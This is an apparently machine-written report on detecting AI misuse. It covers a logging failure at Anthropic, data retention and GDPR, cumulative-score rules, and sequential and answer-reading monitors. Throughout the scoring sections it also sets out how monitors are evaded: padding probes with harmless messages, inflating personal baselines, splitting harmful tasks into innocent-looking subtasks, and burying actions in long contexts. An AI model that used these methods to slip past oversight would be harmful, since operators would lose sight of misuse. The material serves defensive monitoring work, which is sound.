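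The cause was a single configuration setting intended only for internal use. It turned off blocking, which someone testing a model may legitimately want, but it also turned off the log of what the classifiers flagged. No flagged message reached a reviewer, and nobody could find one later without searching the raw transcripts.

About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate fixed answers. The vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted to build a known type of chemical or biological weapon. By contrast, Anthropic manually vets the users it deliberately exempts from these classifiers, checking their organisation's legitimacy and information security.

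The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published the first of these assessments, its *Risk Report* (2026). The report did not take the feedback platforms into account. Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to get forbidden answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely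 that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The result is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the rest. The scan covered only what people wrote, so it could have missed an innocuous-looking question that drew a dangerous reply. The red-teaming transcripts also deserved a closer look, because Anthropic concedes in a footnote to its report that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378 and all were clean, a 95% confidence limit would still allow for more than 30 bad ones among the unread transcripts.

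Anthropic could run the scan only because it still had the conversations. A service that deleted all traffic after 30 days would have lost about ten of the eleven months of conversations by the time it discovered the same gap.

The company concluded from the episode that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with this concern because such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. The post also cites a case in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic noticed this only during a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

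The inference is reasonable because a broken log and a day when nobody sends anything worth flagging both produce no flags. On these platforms, though, red-teamers were deliberately sending dangerous requests, so an empty log should have looked wrong.

### How to notice that a log has stopped

The engineering commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends keeping the log independent of the blocking switch, running known violations through the filters, and matching records of incoming and outgoing traffic. This practical advice does not come from an experiment, but each measure addresses a failure that occurred on the feedback platforms.

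The service can keep the switches for blocking and logging separate by writing the monitor's score to the log before it checks whether blocking is on. If a tester is exempt from blocking, their messages are then still scored and logged, and the log shows the exemption. Switching off the log should require a separate setting, a second person's approval and an expiry date.

An operator can test the whole path from the user's side to the review queue by sending a message that the monitor should flag, then confirming that it appears in the log with the right score, versions and account code. Each route into the model needs its own tests, as does each combination of settings, including those that only staff use. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, could have passed every test on its public service while the feedback platforms logged nothing.

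The test should use messages that the monitor reliably catches, since it is meant to check whether the log is working, not to estimate recall. If the monitor caught only 80% of the test messages, one in five tests would raise a false alarm. The operator also needs to keep a list of the test messages where the monitor can't read it, so that analysts can leave them out of the statistics. If every route is tested hourly, a failure like Anthropic's could last an hour or two before someone heard about it.

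Reconciliation compares the number of requests the model answered with the number the monitor scored. It can catch a partial failure that a few test messages miss. If the model servers answered 1,000,000 requests yesterday and the monitor recorded 998,700 scores, the operator has 1,300 requests to explain. On the feedback platforms, the discrepancy would have averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day.

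This comparison doesn't work if the log holds only flagged cases, because harmless messages and unmonitored ones are then both missing from it and can't be told apart. The service has to record a short receipt for every request, with an ID, a time, a route and the settings in force. The receipt doesn't need to include the message's text, so it intrudes only a little more on users' privacy. The commentary suggests that an independent service should write the receipt before the request goes through.

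The operator should compare counts route by route, since a small platform can fail completely without changing the total much. It should also count requests at a point they must all pass through, such as the model servers or the billing system, because a count at the official gateways would have missed the employee's unlogged agent. Where monitors read only a sample, the expected number of scores is the traffic multiplied by the sampling rate.

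### Protecting the log itself

A log of suspicious conversations is worth stealing, and people who appear in it have a reason to alter it. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025, covers protecting AI operators' data against unauthorised modification, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases AI Data Security Guidance*. For a log, this means a correction should add a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, and the people who run the monitor should not be able to delete its records.

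The operator should also limit each reviewer's access to the cases in their queue, since reviewers don't need to search the whole store. A second log should record who opened which case, because otherwise nobody could detect a reviewer looking up an acquaintance. Encrypting the text with separate keys lets the operator destroy it on schedule, by deleting the keys, while keeping the scores.

Outside contractors can be a security risk. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from a tip that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to its models. They used models outside their assigned work but reached no customer data, The Next Web reports, and Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. An operator that hires outside reviewers would give such vendors access to the log itself.

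An operator should also pay someone to try to disable the monitoring. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. According to ai.rud.is, the company acknowledges that simple ways to disable the monitoring remain, and withheld the details from the public report.

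### How long providers keep conversations

Google's 55-day period applies whether or not a filter flags the prompt, but Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer than unflagged ones. When a consumer deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, but it can keep flagged chats for two years, whether they come from a consumer or an organisation. It may also keep any chat for longer if the law requires it or to combat violations.

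Some business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. A log-only tier therefore cannot keep these messages. Classifiers can still check each message as it arrives, but nobody can review it later or connect it with another message sent a week afterwards.

Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced 30-day retention on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, after which the data is deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty prevents it. Automated systems review the stored data by default.

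The company's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and OpenAI makes the same point. OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Retention can also protect the customer. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer's own systems, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

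Many customers still objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies would have had to update contracts and tell their own clients that a new party was holding their data. Rules on legal privilege or drug-safety reports also restrict who may read some of the material. By early September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI had by then previewed its own system for businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

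| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | What happens to flags |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for its most capable models | With Anthropic, normally for 30 days | Anthropic's automated systems assess the stored data |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due in phases from autumn 2026 | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | They go to the customer, and Anthropic staff need not review them |
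| Anthropic's temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers | Not retained | Live classifiers and enforcement continue |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in testing in August 2026 | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without the text |

Letting the customer keep the log works well when the customer is the likely victim. A bank, for example, can investigate a stolen key faster than Anthropic can, and its staff already have clearance to read the files. But if the customer is a front company for an attacker, it would receive a warning about its own misuse. Storing each customer's data separately may also make it harder to connect accounts at different companies.

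OpenAI's design raises a different problem, because a provider that receives only a signal can't read the text behind it. In the first section's example, only about one flag in fourteen was correct, and someone would have to read the text to tell which. The provider must therefore either act on a flag without checking it or ask the customer to check.

### What data-protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log that an operator can connect to a person. Replacing names with codes lowers the risk to users, but the regulation still applies as long as the operator can reverse the codes.

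The operator needs a legal basis for the processing. Consent is a poor basis for misuse monitoring because a fraudster would refuse it. "Legitimate interests" under Article 6 of the GDPR fits better, but the operator must show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' rights and interests do not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest.

Article 5 limits how much data an operator may keep and for how long, but sets no number of days. An operator that wants to keep flagged text for two years should be able to explain why 30 days would be too short, for instance by showing how long past campaigns ran before anyone detected them. The article also restricts new uses of data already collected. One version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations. An operator that wants to do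 the same should tell users from the start.

Article 13 requires an operator to tell people what data it collects, for what purpose and for how long it keeps the data, but it does not require a notice each time a monitor flags a message. Under Article 15, people can ask for a copy of their data. Unless an exemption applies, the reply may reveal flags that the operator did not intend to disclose, so the operator should decide how to handle such requests before the first one arrives.

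Sensitive disclosures are the hardest part. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. A user who mentions an illness puts health data into the log even if the monitor was looking for fraud. An operator can reduce the problem by storing fewer surrounding turns and removing details that seem irrelevant to the case, but a reviewer needs some of that context.

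Monitoring on this scale usually also requires a written impact assessment before it starts. After a breach, the operator generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### The case against silent logging

When a service blocks a request, the user at least knows that something happened and can rephrase or complain, but a user whose request is silently logged gets an answer and no chance to explain. The flag may stay on file for years, influence how reviewers read that user's next flag, and in a serious case contribute to a report to the police.

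Because harmful messages are rare, most of the people in such a log have done nothing wrong. A monitor for dangerous content picks out conversations about drugs, violence, weapons and hacking, and some of these come from novelists, security engineers and people describing abuse they have suffered. A stolen log would therefore expose more sensitive material than a random selection of conversations would.

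Users who know that a service keeps such a log may also avoid asking questions that it might record as suspicious, such as whether a certain dose of a medicine is dangerous. This effect is hard to measure because the log does not contain the questions people decided not to ask. It is easier to see among organisations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because retention would have exposed its private questions.

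Defenders of logging reply that blocking would treat the same people worse, by refusing their harmless requests. This is a good reason to log messages rather than block them, but it doesn't show that logging is better than allowing them unlogged. To show that, the operator has to establish that review prevents enough harm to justify the intrusion, which is the condition on d from the previous section.

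The other replies concern design. With automated review, people read fewer conversations, and tools such as Clio let analysts study patterns without reading the underlying conversations. Short retention limits what a thief can take, and storing the text with the customer keeps the provider from accumulating it. But most of these measures weaken the log. Thirty-day deletion would have ruined Anthropic's rescan, and an automated reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the monitor will confirm them.

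The strongest protections have also gone to the customers with the most bargaining power. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover people on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. These users are the least likely to have a lawyer read the retention terms, even though they are the most likely to tell a chatbot about an illness or a family crisis.

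## Detecting gradual boundary-testing within one conversation

Without ever asking how to silence an alarm, a burglar can ask how the sensors report to the control panel, then what the panel does when a sensor stops reporting, then how long a security company takes to send someone. A homeowner might ask any of these questions, so a monitor that scores each message separately should give each a low score. Only the sequence is suspicious, so the monitor has to take earlier messages into account to detect it.

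### Why scoring single messages fails

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how little the separate steps of a harmful task reveal. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records. Each task exists both as a single request and as a series of subtasks, six on average. Three guard models, ready-made monitors that label text safe or unsafe, were given every subtask on its own and labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of them benign.

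Most of those labels were correct. On a random sample of 150 subtasks, human judgement agreed with the three guards 95% to 99% of the time. A more accurate guard would therefore make little difference, because the subtasks are harmless when judged without knowledge of their purpose.

The agents themselves also refused far less often when the tasks were split. Six of the seven refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole, but 6% to 17% when they received them as subtasks. These six completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks. Failures were usually due to mistakes in operating the software rather than refusals.

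Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agent's memory between subtasks, as if each came from a different account. Misuse is easier to detect when all the steps arrive in one conversation, but only if the monitor takes the earlier messages into account. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites human testers who, over several turns, got past defences more than 70% of the time, although single-message attacks beat those defences less than 10% of the time. Image generators have the same problem with picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only across the panels. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends that providers keep the user's requests in order and judge them together before generating the next image.

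### Four ways to combine the scores

The cheapest remedy keeps the single-message monitor and adds a rule that combines its scores. Suppose a user sends seven messages that score 0.30, 0.35, 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.40, and the threshold for a single message is 0.5. An operator could track any of these running figures:

- **Maximum:** the highest score so far.
- **Average:** the mean of all scores so far.
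- **Decayed sum:** the previous total multiplied by a factor below 1, here 0.85, plus the new score.
- **Cumulative sum:** S = max(0, previous S + score − 0.2), with an alarm when S reaches 1.0.

| Message | Score | Maximum | Average | Decayed sum | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
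| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.54 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.71 | 1.15 |

The maximum never reaches 0.5, so it adds nothing to single-message scoring. The average is worse, because it can never exceed the maximum. Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that weighted averages also fail to account for persistence. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message and still 0.5 after twenty.

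The cumulative sum, S, raises the alarm at message seven. It subtracts 0.2 from each score, so ordinary messages that score about 0.1 keep S at zero, while a run of slightly suspicious ones pushes it up. Page published this method, called CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial inspection. It needs only one stored number per conversation. The operator should also keep the single-message threshold, because one message that scores 0.95 adds only 0.75 to S and would not raise the alarm by itself.

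The decayed sum also grows as a user persists, but it has a ceiling. With a factor of 0.85, the total for a user who always scores 0.30 approaches 2.0 but never exceeds it. An alarm set at 2.05 will therefore never flag that user, but at message ten it will flag the user in the table if their scores stay at 0.40.

*HRGuard* (2026), which tries to stop manipulation in relationships between chat partners, combines a per-turn threshold with a cumulative one and uses the same decay factor. The gate usually fired at the second turn, and either threshold alone produced much the same triggers as both together. The test conversations were mostly flagged too early to show whether accumulation works, so such rules need to be tested on harder material.

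### How well accumulation works in tests

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the cumulative sum to risk scores that a small added model derives from a language model's internal numbers. It first converts each score p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. When the sum nears the alarm level, the system simulates a few more turns of attack and of ordinary chat, and raises the alarm early if the two simulations differ enough.

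On the main test set, the full system detected 88.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the cumulative sum, it detected 93.8% but wrongly flagged 13.8%. The cumulative sum therefore reduced false alarms, but it missed more attacks and gave later warnings, on average 1.1 turns before the model complied, compared with 1.5 turns without it. Even the lower false-positive rate would produce too many flags to review, about 79,000 a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

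Corll's rule is simpler. It starts with the highest score of any message, adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match any suspicious phrase, and adds 0.15 for each kind of phrase after the first. The service blocks the conversation if the total reaches 0.7. The rule needs no language model because it uses a fixed list of phrases, such as claims that an administrator has approved a request. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations.

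Corll reports a precision of 81.5% on a test set in which 5.5% of conversations were attacks. If only one in a thousand were, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 7%. The test attacks also came from a program that strung known phrases together, and the rule caught none of the attacks in two collections that lacked such phrases. A combining rule can only add up suspicion that the monitor has already detected, and a monitor that relies on a fixed list of phrases detects none when the wording is innocuous.

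Settings can matter more than the choice of rule. When Corll raised the weight for persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77% to 90%. A large group of attacks had phrases worth 0.3 in every message, so the change raised all their scores from 0.675 to exactly 0.7, enough to flag them. An operator who finds a jump like this should check whether many test cases are near-copies of one another.

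### The professional who always scores 0.30

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, may ask about break-ins all day. If each message scores 0.30, the cumulative sum grows by 0.10 per message and triggers the alarm at message 10, only three messages after the user who was testing limits. Setting the alarm at 2.0 widens the gap, but both users still trigger it. The user testing limits does so at message 12, if their scores stay at 0.40, and the penetration tester at message 20.

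If S returns to zero after each alarm, a professional who sends 100 such messages a day will appear in the review queue ten times.

One remedy is to subtract the user's usual score instead of 0.2. With a personal baseline of 0.30, the professional's sum stays at zero. The baseline can come from earlier messages in the conversation or, more reliably, from the account's history.

A patient user can exploit this by asking mildly suspicious questions for a few weeks until the baseline has risen to 0.35. The seven messages in the table would then bring S to only 0.20. If the operator caps personal baselines at 0.30, the same messages bring S to 0.45, and the alarm comes at message 13 if the user keeps scoring 0.40. Even with the cap, a user who stays at 0.30 can continue indefinitely without triggering the alarm. It is safer to have a reviewer read the conversation and grant the higher baseline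 for a fixed period than to let it rise automatically.

Another remedy is to test whether the scores are rising, since the professional's are flat. A straight line fitted to the seven scores rises by about 0.02 per message. If the scores varied at random around a constant level, a rise at least that steep would occur about 2.3% of the time. That might convince a reviewer examining one suspicious conversation, but a service that ran the test on a million harmless conversations would flag about 23,000 of them. Scores can also rise for innocent reasons. A student who starts by asking what a firewall does and ends by asking how attackers get around one may produce the same slope.

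Trend tests are also easy to evade. Corll's rule adds a bonus of 0.2 when scores rise strictly over at least three consecutive turns. The scores in the table climb overall but alternately rise and fall, so the rule would never add the bonus. A user whose scores start at 0.45 and stay there shows no trend.

Padding a conversation with harmless messages can defeat the cumulative sum. A message that scores 0.40 adds 0.20 to S, and two harmless messages that score 0.10 each cancel that increase, so a user who follows every probing question with two about cooking can continue indefinitely without raising the alarm. Lowering the subtracted amount to 0.10 prevents this, because harmless messages then leave S unchanged, but the professional now raises the alarm at message five. In long conversations, random variation around 0.10 would also eventually push S to the alarm level.

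The decayed sum resists short bursts of padding better. After five messages that score zero, it keeps 44% of its value, while the cumulative sum drops by a full point, enough to return it to zero from any value below the alarm threshold. An operator can run both rules on stored scores to see how many extra cases each would add to the queue.

### Language models that read the whole conversation

Adding up scores doesn't account for what the messages are about. Seven questions that each score 0.35 have the same total whether they are unrelated or lead step by step to a break-in. A sequential monitor avoids this problem by using a language model to judge whether the new message and the earlier ones, taken together, serve a harmful purpose.

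In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a monitor of this kind for harmful tasks split across several requests. Each time a new request arrives, the monitor reads all the requests so far, so it can recognise how they fit together, which a guard that looks at a single request cannot do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found the monitor still performed well on cheap models, but that random harmless requests placed between the harmful ones made the goal harder to recognise.

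Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested such monitors in October 2026 on about 6,200 synthetic records of conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. They compared 17 monitor configurations, including Chen and colleagues' prompts. One of their measures was AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

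A monitor that read the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks when it judged the purpose of the requests, and 0.95 when it judged the agent's current action. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message still reached 0.90, which seems to contradict DecompBench. The results probably differ because agents in the Oxford records take openly harmful steps, such as sending phishing emails, whereas Kothamasu and colleagues designed their subtasks so that none would look harmful alone.

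The choice of what to judge mattered much more for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page it reads. The monitor that judged requests had an AUC of only 0.52, while the one that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985. Operators should therefore not assume that a monitor built to detect users testing boundaries also covers agents hijacked by outsiders.

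The monitor's instructions can name specific signs to look for. *TRACE* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an assistant to review the entire conversation before it answers. The assistant checks whether earlier turns set up a fictional scene, a claim of authority or a change of persona that makes the current request more dangerous, and whether the user is asking a refused question again in a different form. The same checks suit a separate monitor. The prompt also tells the assistant not to refuse merely because a topic is sensitive.

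The number of tokens a sequential monitor reads grows quickly with the length of the conversation, because it rereads everything after each new message. For a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, a single-message monitor reads 4,000 tokens and a sequential monitor reads 42,000. With 100 messages, they read 20,000 and about a million. Pramod and colleagues note that a monitor's output can be ten to a hundred times as long if it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

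An operator can reduce the token count from 42,000 to 10,000 by running the monitor after every fifth message. Another option is a cascade, which runs the sequential monitor only when the cumulative sum raises an alarm. A low alarm level, such as 0.5, would trigger the monitor at message four in the earlier example. A small model may also be good enough. In the Oxford tests, both sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks even with a model of 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

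### Reading the answers as well

The user's messages alone don't show how much the assistant has revealed, and the same questions are less dangerous if it has given only general advice than if it has supplied every detail. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads each new answer, along with the conversation so far, before the user sees it. TurnGate is meant to block the first answer that would complete the information needed to do harm.

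Training it required conversations with that turn labelled. The researchers used an automated attacker that pursued harmful aims in chemistry and cybersecurity through innocent-looking questions. It changed course based on the answers and stopped when another model judged that it had obtained enough information. This produced 8,000 harmful dialogues. The researchers also generated 8,000 harmless ones on similar subjects with the same technical vocabulary.

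A 4-billion-parameter model was trained first on the labelled turns and then with rewards that depended on timing. It was rewarded for letting harmless turns through and for blocking at the labelled turn, and penalised for blocking a harmless dialogue, blocking too early or letting the decisive answer through.

| Monitor | Reads the answers | Harmless dialogues blocked | Harmful dialogues missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn |
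|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Yes | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | No | 10.2% | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | No | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Untrained monitor, GPT-5.2 | Yes | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| TurnGate | Yes | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, missed almost all the attacks even though it received the full history. Showing a whole conversation to a monitor designed for single messages therefore does not make it a sequential monitor. The sequential monitor did far worse here than in the Oxford tests, especially on a small model, probably in large part because some harmless conversations resemble the attacks. Whether cheap models suffice therefore depends on how closely the harmless traffic resembles the harmful.

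The untrained GPT-5.2 monitor received the same input as TurnGate, including the answers, and still missed 79% of the harmful dialogues. TurnGate's advantage must therefore come largely from its training on labelled turns, which an operator would have to repeat for other kinds of misuse. TurnGate missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity dialogues after training on chemistry alone, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity.

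Shen and colleagues also let the attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks by backing up and trying another route, using the refusals to learn which routes to abandon. The attacker achieved 26% of its goals with one round of five attempts, and nearly 68% with five rounds.

A log-only tier can check the model's actual answers without delaying them. *THRD* (2026) describes a system in which one component checks each answer after the user has received it, then uses the result in the decision on the next turn. The paper's rationale is that one partly helpful answer seldom does the damage alone but shows where the conversation is heading. This holds for gradual approaches, but not when the last question draws out the one detail that matters.

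Early flags also do less damage in a log than in a system that blocks. TurnGate stopped 41% of harmful dialogues too early, which would frustrate a user who was still asking innocent questions. If it only logged them, the service could keep recording, and a reviewer would have the start of the conversation. If early flags count as successes, TurnGate caught 82% of the harmful dialogues.

### Whether the flag comes in time

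Pramod and colleagues also measured when the monitor raised its flag, which an AUC of 0.95 does not show. In each harmful conversation, they marked a harm window that runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the agent carries out the user's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user has an agent write an email asking a company's staff for their passwords. The agent drafts the email at message 14, but the researchers do not count this as harmful yet. It commits to sending the email at message 25 and forwards the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to prevent the theft.

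The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The results below are for split tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
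| The whole conversation, judging the latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another call has quoted | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitors that judged actions placed their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful conversations. The monitor with the best AUC did so least often of the four. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, often on preparations that did no direct harm. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found one where nothing harmful had appeared at all.

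Strict scoring explains some of the gap. The monitor that judged requests often flagged the user's message just before the agent agreed to it, which counts as one message early. Allowing four messages of grace raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the same data they used for scoring. With thresholds set on separate data, the share for Gemma fell by about 12 points on average.

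For a log-only tier, the measure is most useful for deciding which flags are urgent. An early flag lets a reviewer watch the rest of the conversation if the review queue moves quickly enough. The operator would still need a much stricter threshold than one that flags 10% of harmless conversations.

The records have weaknesses too. Gemma wrote all the agents' messages and simulated every tool, and language models marked where harm began. When two different models marked the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The researchers caution that good results on the benchmark don't show how well the monitor handles users who deliberately try to evade it.

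### Flags on requests that the model refused

Pramod and colleagues also built 1,644 conversations, each identical to a harmful one until the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have committed to harm, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most models. The monitor that judged requests scored the refusal message between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on all but the smallest model. These scores reflected the subject, even though the agent had just declined to continue.

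The researchers count these flags as errors because no harm followed and the user may be interrupted or reported for a request the model refused. This is right for a system that blocks, but an operator looking for boundary-testing has a reason to disagree, since someone probing for the limit leaves a series of refusals.

Because the log includes the model's answer, the queue can satisfy both concerns by treating refused requests separately. A single refusal should rank low, since most people who get one have asked a clumsy question, and the refusal leaves nothing more to prevent. Five refusals on the same subject followed by an answer should rank high.

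Repeated attempts are fairly easy to find by comparing the text of the user's messages. Corll counts the three-word sequences that two consecutive messages share and divides by the number of distinct sequences across both. If the result exceeds 0.5 for at least three pairs in a row, the rule adds 0.7 to the conversation's score, which is enough to trigger a block by itself. The rule skips messages shorter than 20 tokens, because short replies such as "try again" would often match by chance.

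This catches a user who changes a word or two between attempts. Detecting a user who rewrites the whole question requires a sequential monitor, which can recognise the same request in new words. A user may also repeat a question because the first answer was unhelpful, so the operator should count only repetitions that follow a refusal.

### Very long conversations

A monitor that reads an entire record can still miss a harmful step surrounded by a lot of harmless activity. In 2026 tests of monitors for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before them. The models were worst at detecting actions in the middle of the record. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the dangerous actions and 100,000 after, Opus 4.6 detected only about 5% of the actions when it answered without reasoning first.

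These tests covered agents that disabled a firewall or leaked data, not users who tested limits. The dangerous actions took up only a short stretch of the record, so harm spread throughout it could be even harder to detect. Few chats reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, but a coding agent can use that many in a single job. Newer models have replaced all three, and an operator would have to repeat the test to know whether the new ones do better.

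Conversation length affects some monitors more than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, which could not have been predicted from their short-session results. Averaging the seven would have shown a gentle decline that none of them had individually. The easiest precaution is to pad known harmful conversations with harmless ones from the operator's own traffic and check recall at each length the service handles.

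Several remedies helped partly in the coding tests:

- **Reasoning before the verdict** usually improved recall, though one of the three models gained nothing from it on one of the tests.
- **Checking at several points** gave the monitor a chance to see the dangerous action while it was still recent. The cost rises with every check, because each one rereads the record from the start.
- **Reminders** after each tool call to look for harmful actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones that had padding on both sides.
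- **Extra training** on artificial examples improved results on similar examples and barely carried over to the harder test.

Another option is to give the monitor less to read. The Oxford monitor with the best timing uses one call to pick out suspicious passages and a second to judge only those. The second call reads a page instead of a whole session, but it can't recover a passage that the first one missed. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Arike and others that monitors often do better when given less to read.

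They also cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several submissions. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it. The monitor that caught it kept a running record of what had looked suspicious so far, much as the cumulative sum keeps a running number.

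## Finding patterns in one account's history

When a user opens a new conversation, the model no longer has access to its earlier refusals, and a cumulative score kept for one conversation resets to zero. To connect a question asked on Monday with one asked on Thursday, the service has to store something under the account, whether a few numbers, the messages themselves or summaries of them.

### The share of messages flagged

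The record that takes the least storage is the violation rate, which is the number of flagged messages divided by the number sent. Sumers and colleagues describe it as a standard way to identify harmful users from flags on single messages. The invented figures below show one month of activity on three accounts.

| Account | Messages | Flagged | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
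| Careful misuser | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Ordinary user | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The misuser is planning to break into one company's network. Only 30 of the account's 400 messages serve that aim, and they are worded carefully enough that the monitor flags four of them. The other 370 involve emails and spreadsheets. If reviewers look at every account with more than 5% of its messages flagged, they see the penetration tester's account but miss the misuser's. Lowering the limit to 1% would bring in the misuser, along with every ordinary user with one false alarm per hundred messages.

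Ranking accounts by their number of flags instead of the share of their messages flagged does not help. The penetration tester still comes first, and a harmless business that sends 10,000 messages a month gets about 100 flags if the false-positive rate is 1%.

The misuser's rate is low mainly because the account is also used for ordinary work. On a separate account used only for the break-in, the same four flags would give a rate of 13%. Anyone who knows about the measure can easily lower their rate by sending harmless messages.

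New accounts have the opposite problem. One flag in two messages is a rate of 50%, but it means very little. A common correction is to add 100 messages and one flag to every account's totals before calculating its rate. The new account's rate then becomes 2 in 102, or about 2%, while the penetration tester's falls only to 14% because the tester has a long record.

This correction does not help identify the misuser. All four flagged messages are about the same company's remote-access system, but the rate does not reflect this.

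### Signs of repeated probing

A user's behavior after a refusal can reveal more than the number of flags on their account. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes several signs to look for. It is a position paper without experiments, so an operator would have to measure how often each sign appears in harmless accounts.

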